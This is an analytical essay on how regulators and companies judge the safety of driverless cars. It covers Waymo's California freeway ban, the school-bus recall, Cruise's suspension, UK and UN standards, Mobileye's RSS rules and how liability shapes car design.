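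Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on US 101 and that its cars hit nothing (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). It also stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere else it offered them, although the DMV has no authority outside California. The pause affected five of 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

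To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not set a date for their return, and none of the reported conditions concerns how often the cars crash.

### Waymo's record on ordinary streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets (roads other than freeways). The table gives crashes per million miles.

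| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is injured | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Someone is seriously injured or killed | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's figures come from the crash reports it must file with NHTSA, which include crashes that were not its fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, with more weight given to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The other two rows are not adjusted for underreporting. IIHS, working independently on older data, found 81% fewer injury crashes.

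One criticism is that Waymo's cars often have nobody inside, so a crash has fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect using federal crash reports from several companies. It found that 28% of crashes involving a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving a human-driven car. The share rose to 44% when the driverless car had a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These figures don't measure how often crashes happen. Waymo responds that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and the airbag figures show the same reduction.

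Streetsblog USA (2026) also argues that being safer than the average human driver is far too low a bar. Waymo accepts that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be useful, but says nobody records how many miles they drive. It does cite a study, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, that compared its cars with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older cars. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims.

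Deaths in crashes involving Waymos are still too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* describes two fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, neither of which the Waymo clearly caused. Koopman's method divides each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths over 127 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 1.6 over the same distance. The article accepts that numbers this small prove nothing by themselves.

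Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, concludes that we don't know. That is right about deaths and about companies that don't publish their mileage, but it is hard to defend for Waymo's injury crashes, since the reduction is large and an independent group found almost the same figure. The comparison with professional drivers is less settled. The group Impact NYC claimed in a report that Waymo's cars have more serious crashes than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars, but Miller (2026) rejects the claim, and Waymo says no public data allow a proper comparison.

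The most important limit of these figures for the California order is that they exclude freeways, as does the IIHS study. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so the DMV had no good freeway record to weigh against a strange freeway error.

### Total harm or a careful driver

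A regulator can judge driverless cars by total harm, and allow them if fewer people would be hurt or killed than with human drivers. Or it can compare the car with a careful driver in each situation. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in any specific situation a driverless car should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

Under the total-harm test, an error that no human would make matters only for the harm it does. By Waymo's figures, its cars would need to have 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles to be as dangerous as the average driver. That increase is more than four times their current rate from all causes. The Argument uses this reasoning against Zipper, who had pointed out that driverless cars drive into floodwater and through crime scenes where police have their guns drawn. The article replies that he should have asked how often this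 happens compared with how often the cars avoid crashes that a person would have had.

Crash statistics reveal a danger only after it has hurt someone. A Waymo that drives through a work zone and hits nobody adds nothing to the total, even if it misses a worker by a foot. A regulator could include near misses, but it would have to estimate how often similar incidents would kill someone.

A non-human error is by definition one that an attentive and competent driver would almost never make, so it counts against the car under the careful-driver test, even if the car prevents crashes elsewhere. In the earlier example, in which driverless cars cut deaths from 100 to 30, the cars would pass the total-harm test and fail the careful-driver test because of the 20 deaths that human drivers would have avoided. But under the careful-driver test, a car would be excused for hitting a child whom no careful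 driver could have avoided, even if a better machine could have stopped.

"Almost never" is hard to apply because careful people do occasionally misread roadworks. A fair comparison needs to count the closed lanes that human drivers and driverless cars avoided as well as the ones they entered. Waymo does not seem to publish how many its cars avoided, and nobody collects that number for human drivers. The number hardly matters when a fleet has entered closed freeway zones more than a dozen times in a few months, but judging a rarer mistake would depend on it.

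### Stopped school buses

The school-bus recall shows how the two tests can lead a company and its critics to argue about different things. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus, and NHTSA began an investigation in October. Waymo had updated the software in all its cars by 17 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. But on 20 November the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month. CBT News says some of them came after Waymo had told the district about software updates.

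The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked whether it had, in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service, saying its fixes were sufficient. The formal recall in December covered the update the cars already had, and more incidents followed in January.

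NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation that cars which had stopped for a school bus, or were stopping, drove on while its lights were still flashing because Waymo had designed the software to avoid blocking priority vehicles. That is sensible around an ambulance, but a school bus letting children off doesn't need a clear path. Koopman doubts that this fully explains the failures, since many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed.

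When an Austin television station asked about the latest violation, Waymo replied that its cars injure pedestrians 12 times less often than human drivers do. This may well be true, but it does not address the violation. Koopman notes that a human driver could not get out of a ticket by citing an excellent record or saying that nobody was hurt.

Koopman also compares the number of violations. Waymo had 24 from about 200 cars, or 12 for every 100 cars. Austin's cameras had caught other drivers more than 7,000 times in an area with roughly 700,000 residents, a rate he puts at about 1%. About 98% of the drivers who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive another. Koopman's comparison exaggerates the difference, because a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day and passes far more buses than a family car. If it passed 12 times as many, the rates per bus passed would be about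 equal. The finding about repeat offences is stronger evidence, since a ticket seems to have changed how people drove, while two software fixes did not stop the Waymos from committing violations.

Stopping Waymo's cars at school times, as the district asked, seems unlikely to have made Austin's roads safer. If this had moved a million miles of traffic to human drivers, they would have had about 2.7 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars, based on Waymo's figures for Austin, including about 0.17 in which someone was seriously hurt or killed. To outweigh those serious crashes, each of Waymo's 24 illegal passes would have needed about a one in 140 chance of seriously injuring a child. That seems too high, because at that rate the 7,000 passes by other drivers would have seriously injured about 50 children.

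So a full suspension at school times would probably have done more harm than good. But if human drivers had taken over only 100,000 miles, the break-even point would be about one in 1,400, and the conclusion would be much less clear.

Koopman suggests less disruptive options, such as having Waymo avoid scheduled bus stops or treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading. Austin has had an app for tracking its school buses since 2016. These restrictions would move very few miles to human drivers, so someone who cared only about total harm should support them too.

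### The child in Santa Monica

After one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica at less than 6 mph, Waymo estimated that a human driver in the same situation would have hit her at 14 mph. It based the estimate on a model of a driver it described as "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", which is a higher standard than the average driver.

Waymo and Koopman therefore use the same test in this case, but Waymo applies it from when the child came into view, and Koopman applies it from the car's approach to the school.

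If Waymo's own figures are right and the braking was constant, the car would have stopped just short of her had it been going a little over 1 mph slower when it began to brake. Energy depends on the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 removes 17² − 6² = 253 units. A car going 15.9 mph has only 253 units to begin with, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it. These estimates make the Waymo's braking look impressive, but they also support Koopman's complaint about its approach.

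Some of Waymo's admirers have overstated its safety benefit. A blog post by reallyducksoup (2026) says that a child hit by a Waymo would probably have died if she had been hit at 14 mph, but it gives no source, and most pedestrians survive being hit at that speed. The Waymo probably injured her less than a human driver approaching at the same speed would have.

### Cruise's crash and what it told regulators

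Cruise lost far more than Waymo has. On 24 October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, California's DMV suspended its permits to test and operate without drivers. The department cited problems with the driving, including a finding that the cars were not safe for public operation, and also said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

The DMV said that the day after the crash, Cruise showed its officials video that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't tell them that the car had then moved off with the woman underneath. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it and nobody had pointed out the dragging. Cruise paid fines to a California regulator and NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine for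 a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024.

Cruise's driving error was an extreme example of an error human drivers don't make, so it would fail the careful-driver test regardless of the rest of the company's record. Cruise published too little about its mileage for a good estimate of total harm.

The suspension does not establish how severely the DMV would have treated the dragging if Cruise had described it fully from the start. Waymo reported its work-zone errors and recalled its cars, and the DMV withdrew only its permission to drive on freeways. The difference is consistent with concealment making Cruise's punishment much worse, but a Cruise car had also seriously injured someone, and the DMV had already asked the company to halve its fleet that August after other incidents.

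Honest reporting matters whichever test a regulator uses, because most of the evidence comes from the companies. Jang used an AI model to read the crash descriptions that companies send to NHTSA. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other party. The model, given only the company's account, identified seven of them. Jang thinks the model was influenced by how the companies described the crashes, despite instructions to consider only where the vehicles touched.

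### What the law requires

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. These must aim for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads to be safer overall than they would otherwise be, so a company could not rely on meeting one test to excuse failing the other.

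However, "a level of safety" is looser than Koopman's rule, which applies to each specific situation. A court or regulator could read the phrase as comparing a car's overall crash rate with that of careful drivers, rather than average ones. Then a car that occasionally drove between cones could still qualify if it was safe enough the rest of the time. The Act separately requires an acceptably low risk of committing traffic offences, so some strange errors would count against a car before anyone was hurt. How strict the Act will be depends on the principles and on how the government tests the vehicles.

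The United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations has used a similar benchmark since 2020. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, bars them from causing reasonably foreseeable and preventable crashes. It includes a mathematical model of a competent and careful driver for deciding which crashes are preventable. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then builds up to firm braking over 0.6 seconds. Engineers can simulate another vehicle cutting in and check whether their system avoids every crash that this driver would avoid.

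A formula like this makes the careful-driver standard testable, but it covers only the reaction to a hazard the driver has already noticed. It leaves out knowing what a row of cones means or slowing down outside a school. If regulators reduced the standard to reaction times, machines would pass most easily in situations where they are already better than people, and the test would miss most of the errors that human drivers would not make.

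In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation that covers a much wider range of automated driving and also uses the competent and careful driver as its benchmark. Companies would have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

California's rules do not name either test, but they let the DMV act when it considers a company's cars unsafe. The freeway order suggests that the DMV looks at particular hazards as well as overall results. New rules in 2026 also let police cite the company for its cars' traffic violations, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. The DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit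 if its cars do not comply. These rules bring California closer to the ticketing that Koopman thinks has worked on Austin's drivers.

US federal law has no minimum standard for how well a driverless car must drive. NHTSA can require a recall if a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Because a recall concerns a particular defect, a car with a good overall record can still be recalled. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymos that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

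Congress has considered bills that would go further. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require companies to prepare a safety case, let each manufacturer sell many more vehicles without conventional controls such as steering wheels, and limit states' power to set their own standards. The Stay in Your Lane Act, a Senate bill, would make companies define the conditions in which their cars can drive safely and keep the cars within them. This is close to what Koopman wants for school buses, because a company would have to exclude situations that its cars kept getting wrong.

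| Rules | Test for how the car drives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | Passed in May 2024; the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Competent and careful driver | In force since 2021, for motorway lane-keeping systems |
| UN draft on automated driving | Competent and careful driver | Approved by a working party in January 2026 and sent for a final vote that June |
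| California's permit rules | DMV's judgment of whether the cars are safe | In force; the freeway order has no end date |
| US federal law | No unreasonable risk from a defect | In force; the bills appear to be still before Congress |

### Strictness and delay

The first reason to respond strictly to Waymo's freeway errors is that they kept happening. Its cars entered closed work zones in April, May and November, and the November incidents came after a recall intended to prevent them. Koopman argues from the school bus errors that if a company twice says it has fixed a problem and the problem continues, its testing has missed something the company was specifically looking for. The testing may also be missing faults that nobody is looking for.

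A failed software fix ought to worry people who care only about total harm. Waymo's safety record comes from many versions of its software, so it predicts the next version's safety only if Waymo's testing reliably catches new faults. Crash rates have stayed low through many updates, so Koopman goes too far in thinking that most of Waymo's miles are weak evidence about the current software. But a failed fix is a good reason to trust the record less in the situation it was meant to address.

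Road workers also have an unusually strong claim to protection, because they are on foot beside fast traffic and depend on drivers understanding what cones mean. NHTSA records that the cars might enter work zones and "drive at speed" there, and a worker hit at freeway speed would probably die. Unlike passengers, who can choose not to ride in a Waymo, workers have no say in which cars drive past them.

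The case against strictness is that people die while regulators wait. More than 39,000 people died on American roads in a year, according to the neurosurgeon Schneier quotes. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years until they are much safer. By Waymo's figures for city streets, human drivers have about 15 more injury crashes than its cars every five million miles, one of them serious or fatal.

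Public expectations may push regulators to wait. In *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says people are wrong to expect the technology to work perfectly. But he also thinks it will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to win their trust. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* quotes Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, complaining that people have demanded flawless machines "while quietly accepting a human driving record" with tens of thousands of deaths. For example, nobody proposed closing freeways to human drivers after about 900 people died in American work-zone crashes in 2023, nearly all of which involved human drivers.

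A state can suspend human drivers who hit workers, but it can't suspend everyone else for their mistakes. Waymo's cars all use the same driving software, so restricting the whole fleet is like restricting one driver and is less unfair than it looks. The DMV also restricted the cars only on the type of road where they kept making the mistake.

The argument about delay is also weaker for freeways than for city streets. The RAND study concerned introducing automated cars across the country over decades, not a pause on one type of road. Human drivers crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, so each mile returned to them does less harm, and nobody has shown that Waymo is safer than people on freeways. Waymo can also keep learning during the pause by testing there with specialists at the wheel. The order could still do some harm, for example if passengers switch to human-driven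 cars for the whole trip, but probably little compared with taking Waymo off the streets altogether.

Suspending all of Waymo's driving over the same errors would be much harder to justify. Waymo makes these errors on freeways, and a full suspension could move hundreds of thousands of rides a week to human drivers on the streets where Waymo has its best safety evidence.

Counting the freeway work zones that Waymo's cars pass correctly would help the DMV decide when to lift the order. If test cars passed 3,000 in a row without a specialist intervening, the DMV could be about 95% confident that they fail less than once in 1,000. For the same confidence that they fail less than once in 100,000, the cars would have to pass 300,000 in a row. Strictly speaking, the count would have to restart whenever Waymo made an important change to the software.

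## How does the prospect of blame shape the design of driverless cars?

A mistake human drivers rarely make can lead to damages, a recall or the loss of a driverless-car company's permit, so engineers have reasons beyond safety to prevent such mistakes, or at least be able to explain them. Companies add sensors, compare their software with a model of an attentive driver, write formal rules to keep the car from causing crashes, and keep detailed records. They also limit where the cars may drive and employ remote staff to advise them. Most of these measures would make sense even if nobody sued, but blame does harm when it makes a more dangerous car cheaper to run than a safer one.

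### When the more dangerous car is cheaper

Suppose a company has to choose between two designs that would drive the same number of miles and have equally severe crashes. Design A would have 40 crashes, all of kinds familiar from human driving. Design B would be safer, with 25 crashes, but 10 of them would come from errors that human drivers do not make.

If a familiar crash costs the company one unit and a non-human error costs *m* units, Design A costs 40 units and Design B costs 15 + 10*m*. The two costs are equal when *m* is 2.5. Above that, Design A is cheaper for the company, even though it is more dangerous.

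| Cost of a non-human error | Design A | Design B | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25 | B |
| 1.3 | 40 | 28 | B |
| 2.5 | 40 | 40 | Neither |
| 4 | 40 | 55 | A |

Nobody seems to have measured *m*. Rachlinski and Wistrich's judges awarded about 1.3 times as much against a driverless taxi as against a human driver for an identical crash, so their figure measures the extra blame for being a machine. That extra blame would apply to every crash in both designs, so design A would cost 52 and design B 32.5, and the company would still choose B. The extra blame might make a company slower to replace human drivers, but it would not push it towards the more dangerous of two driverless cars.

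Suspensions can cost a company money on top of damages. If a familiar crash costs $100,000, design A costs $4 million and design B $2.5 million before any penalty for strangeness, so a single suspension of design B costing more than $1.5 million would make design A less expensive. Suspensions don't require an injury. The I-280 incident that preceded California's freeway order hurt nobody, as Barmann (2026) notes in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*.

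The company could also keep design B and fix its strange errors. If *m* is 4, fixing four of the ten lowers the cost to 39, making B cheaper again. A heavy penalty for non-human errors is useful when engineers can fix them at a reasonable price, but dangerous when they cannot.

### A model of an attentive driver

Waymo uses an imaginary human driver to help decide whether its software is ready. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, call this model NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. A conflict is a situation in which road users will collide unless one of them acts. The model's reaction time and evasive manoeuvres come from data on human drivers, but it is more attentive than any real driver and never gets drunk or looks at a phone. Kusano and colleagues defend the benchmark by saying that reasonable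 driving means being attentive and unimpaired, which is close to how negligence law describes a reasonable person.

Waymo's engineers run new software through a library of simulated conflicts. In each group of similar conflicts, the software has to do about as well as a model of a human driver, or better, so that a good average cannot hide a weakness with one type of road user. The software doesn't have to beat the model in every conflict, partly because the model can try braking, swerving left and swerving right and then keep the best result, which no real driver can do.

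*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness* reports a test that compared Waymo's software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver on 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software prevented 12 of the crashes and the model prevented 10. The software cut the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%. A difference of two crashes is too small to prove much, although the software did better than the model on injury risk in every simulated event.

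These tests cover conflicts that somebody else starts by doing something surprising, so they leave out cases where the car starts the conflict itself, such as by driving between cones. Koopman made this objection in Safe Autonomy's *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022). He approved of the benchmark, but wrote that beating people at what they do badly is half the job and the other half is avoiding "stupid" mistakes that people would probably not make. One of his examples was a Waymo confused by construction cones, four years before the construction-zone recall.

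In June 2026 Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model based on research by Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Following active inference, a theory from neuroscience, the simulated driver holds beliefs about what other people on the road will do, revises them as evidence accumulates, and chooses actions that should minimize surprises. According to Waymo (2026), ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether.

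Koopman found that Waymo's defence of the Santa Monica crash lacked anticipation, so ReD could be a real improvement. But Schumann and colleagues tested their model on a car braking ahead, an oncoming car crossing into the lane and a car failing to give way at a junction. These situations are unlike a school street at drop-off time, and even less like a row of cones.

Obeying speed limits would not have been enough in Santa Monica either. The NTSB records that the Waymo was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. In its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation, NHTSA says it expects to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools when children are arriving or leaving. A company can prepare for that question only if its model of a good driver includes slowing down before there is anyone to avoid.

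### Rules for never causing a crash

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, started from the law. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned the duty to take reasonable care into mathematics and called the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It has five rules:

- do not hit someone from behind;
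- do not cut in recklessly;
- right of way is given, not taken;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- if you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

The first rule becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap behind another car:

*d* = *vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)² ÷ 2*b* − *w*² ÷ 2*c*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *w* the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes *r* seconds to respond, might accelerate at up to *a* in that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The car in front brakes no harder than *c*.

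Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), *a* is 2, *b* is 5 and *c* is 8 metres per second squared. A car that responds in half a second needs a gap of 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. A person who takes a second and a half to respond needs about 60 metres.

If the gap becomes too small, the car has to brake until it is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *c*. If everyone followed the full set of rules, there would be no crashes. Other people will not, so an RSS car can still crash, but it should never cause the crash. Solomon, in *Mobileye's CEO sets out formula for safe and cheap self-driving cars*, described RSS as a model that determines who is to blame.

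The proof depends on the values the company assumes. If it assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, the gap for the faster car would grow from 29 metres to 54, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that traffic could not then flow normally. They want regulators to set the values.

Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where the safest car would crawl in case a child ran out. With the 0.3-second reaction and hard braking from the earlier pedestrian example, a car could stop in time from about 15 mph if a child appeared 5 metres ahead, but only from 8 mph if the child appeared 2 metres ahead. No formula can decide which distance to plan for, so Koopman and Waymo could both accept RSS and still disagree about how fast the car in Santa Monica should have been going.

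RSS also assumes that the car has detected what is around it. Mobileye treats perception separately because two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead but may disagree on whether to yield to it. A car that does not recognise a closed lane could drive into it while keeping a safe distance from every other vehicle.

Human drivers follow a similar unwritten code, but Intel (2019), which owned Mobileye, pointed out that it is nearly impossible to enforce because detecting a violation takes a detailed analysis of the traffic. A driverless car records the speeds and distances needed for that analysis. Waymo uses its cars' sensor records to estimate how hard each collision was, and says that 43% of the collisions it has had to report to NHTSA changed the vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

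A driverless car's logs can help or hurt the company. Uber's logs hurt it after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg. In Santa Monica, Waymo's cameras recorded a child coming out from between two vehicles. The footage supports Waymo's account of its braking, but it may also show how many warnings there were on the street.

### A baby on the road and two flat tyres

Mobileye does not think it is enough for a car to crash less often than people. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) also requires the company to eliminate "unreasonable risk" and say openly where it draws the line. *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, a Driving Vision News report on a 2025 talk by Amnon Shashua, gives the example of a baby lying on the road. This almost never happens, so a car that could not recognise a baby would have practically the same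 crash statistics as one that could, but everyone expects a human driver to stop.

Mobileye sorts errors into four types and has a different remedy for each.

| Type of error | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Planning error | Misjudging what another driver intends | RSS |
| Identifiable fault | A sensor breaks | Detect the fault and use a backup |
| Reproducible error | Not recognising a baby on the road | Find it in testing and remove it, if the risk is unreasonable |
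| "Black swan" | A rare AI failure that nobody can predict or repeat | Independent systems, so that at least two have to fail |

The car does not detect a reproducible error when it happens, but engineers can easily recreate it on a test track. They do not have to eliminate every such error. Mobileye counts two tyres going flat at once as a reasonable risk.

Courts also care whether an error can be repeated and whether the company could have found it. If an expert can make a car repeat its error on camera, that is good evidence of a design defect, and a company that could have found the error with a day's testing has a poor excuse for missing it. Repetition also mattered to California's DMV. A rare, unforeseeable failure is easier to defend, at least in Europe, where a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect.

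An American jury can infer a defect from the kind of crash, even if no one can reproduce it. If a car drove into a parked fire engine once in 200 million miles, the crash might be a rare event that no one could have foreseen, but jurors would probably still think that something must have been wrong with the car.

The public's judgments fit Mobileye's categories even less well. In the experiments, blame depended on how easy the situation was and how much warning the driver had. A witness to a crash also cannot know whether the car would make the same error again. A repeatable error can also be one that people make, such as driving on in glare. Everyone would agree on the example of the baby on the road, because the error is repeatable and no attentive person would make it.

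Mobileye's promise to be open about the risks it accepts lets regulators object before anyone is hurt, but it could count against the company in front of a jury. Mock jurors punish companies for weighing safety against cost, and a published list of risks the company considers reasonable is a record of doing that. The family of someone killed by a car with two flat tyres, for example, could use the list as evidence.

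### Sensors that back each other up

Redundancy is the remedy for black swans. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The company then combines the two systems in one vehicle. If each system missed a critical object once in 10,000 encounters, and their failures were unrelated, both would miss it once in 100 million.

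But failures are often related. If some object defeats both systems once in a million encounters, the combined failure rate is at least one in a million, which is 100 times the rate of one in 100 million found by multiplying the separate rates. Redundancy works best against detection errors. Cameras and lidar can both detect a row of cones without the software recognizing that the cones close the lane.

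In a talk covered by Slashdot, Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov said the company's sensors are complementary, "not backups to each other," because together they give a better view than any of them alone.

Separate systems will sometimes disagree, so the car needs a rule for what to do then. If it brakes whenever the cameras, the radar or the lidar detects a reason to brake, it will brake needlessly about three times as often as it would with only one of them, according to Driving Vision News. Attentive people rarely make this error on a fast road, and the driver behind may not expect it. A majority vote would help with braking, but not with choices that have more than two answers, such as how far to steer. Mobileye instead uses a second system to check the main system's plan and a third to take over if the plan fails the check.

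The number of sensors a car needs depends on what it must do when one fails. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) removed sensors one at a time from a proposed design and counted the new gaps in what the car could reliably detect after a fault. It found 292 gaps under the baseline rules and 73 when the car was allowed to stop safely after any of five kinds of sensing fault. A company can therefore save on sensors by letting its cars stop more often, and other road users bear some of the consequences.

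### Cars that stop when unsure

Engineers call a driverless car's safe stop a minimal risk condition. The car slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. If it hits nothing, the company can defend itself well against most accusations of careless driving. But an attentive human driver who is unsure what to do seldom stops in a traffic lane and waits for instructions.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of what can go wrong when driverless cars stop. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. First responders had to move the car by hand. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once and blocked narrow streets in North Beach. Several robotaxis in Austin pulled over because of a storm,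 as their makers intended, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

The table by Tandon and colleagues has 11 entries. Six are about driverless cars stopping in the wrong place, four mainly involve cars moving when they should not have, for example by driving away from police officers, and one is about a food-delivery robot. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that nobody collects these incidents centrally, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. It also doesn't show how many crashes the same caution prevented.

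They also include the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and attribute the extra harm to its sudden stop. But the dragging, one of the worst non-human errors on record, began when the car moved again. Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and was pulling out of traffic to reduce risk, which would have been sensible after an ordinary bump.

Caution can also cause problems on a large scale, as it did during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions by treating them as four-way stops, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sent remote staff so many requests to confirm it was safe to go that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

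Tandon and colleagues mention a team of 70 remote operators on duty at a time. If 280 cars asked for help at the same moment and each request took a minute, the last car would wait at its junction for four minutes. According to Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, some robotaxis were blocking others. The operators may therefore also have to free the cars in the right order.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen cars after an earthquake or during a fire. Koopman told Insurance Journal, in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now require some proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. The confirmation check that caused the delay during the outage was meant to prevent a crash, so a strict regulator and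 a cautious engineer want opposite things.

Remote staff usually advise the car rather than drive it. After the Santa Monica crash, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. Staff could help more by driving the car remotely, but a network delay could then cause a crash. *Automated vehicles* (2026) calls human intervention seemingly paradoxical in a system created to remove human error, and recommends more reliable hardware, including backup power, to reduce the need for it. Remote staff also make mistakes, as with the Austin school bus. People tend to put more blame on a human when one is involved, but that would not save the company money, because it employs the person.

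It would be better if the cars' software were uncertain less often. In one version of Kimbrell and colleagues' simulator experiment, the software used its common-sense rules only when it was uncertain. Tandon and colleagues cite software that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, though in controlled conditions without smoke or rain. They also describe the Work Zone Data Exchange, a US government scheme that publishes lane closures in a form cars can use. It would clearly help with cones, but it covers only the places where local agencies take part.

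The most direct precaution is to keep the cars out of situations they handle badly. Kusano and colleagues describe Waymo starting in small areas and easy conditions, then expanding as the evidence improves. In 2022 its robotaxi service still excluded freeways. Limits like this prevent both bad guesses and bad stops in the excluded situations, but people still do that driving.

### Has liability changed a design?

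There is good evidence that expected blame has influenced how engineers set their goals. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues began their 2017 paper with the premise that society is unlikely to tolerate deaths caused by machines. They put the rate for human drivers at one death per million hours of driving and assumed that a machine would need to be 1,000 times safer. By their estimate, demonstrating this on the road would take 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after any change to the code. This was one of their main arguments for a model whose safety they could prove. But they based the thousandfold target on comparisons with airbags and aircraft, not on any study of what the public or juries would accept.

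A week after Uber's car killed Herzberg, Shashua (2018) opened *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts* by saying that society expects driverless cars to meet a higher standard than human drivers. But the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model already existed by then.

The prospect of blame may affect which sensors a company uses. Driving Vision News puts Mobileye's advanced driver-assistance system at $2,000 to $2,500 and the version that lets the driver look away on highways at $4,500 to $6,000. The more expensive version adds lidar and more radar. A company that can no longer blame the driver has a strong financial reason to buy better sensors, but it also has a strong safety reason, because nobody is watching the road. The price difference doesn't show how much each reason matters. Dolgov, who also wants more than cameras in driverless cars, gives safety as his reason.

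Regulators have had a more visible effect than courts. California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways within days of the November incidents, and Waymo had already changed its software in earlier recalls. No insurer's terms, company filing or engineer's account seems to show that a driverless-car company changed a design because of the damages it expected to pay.

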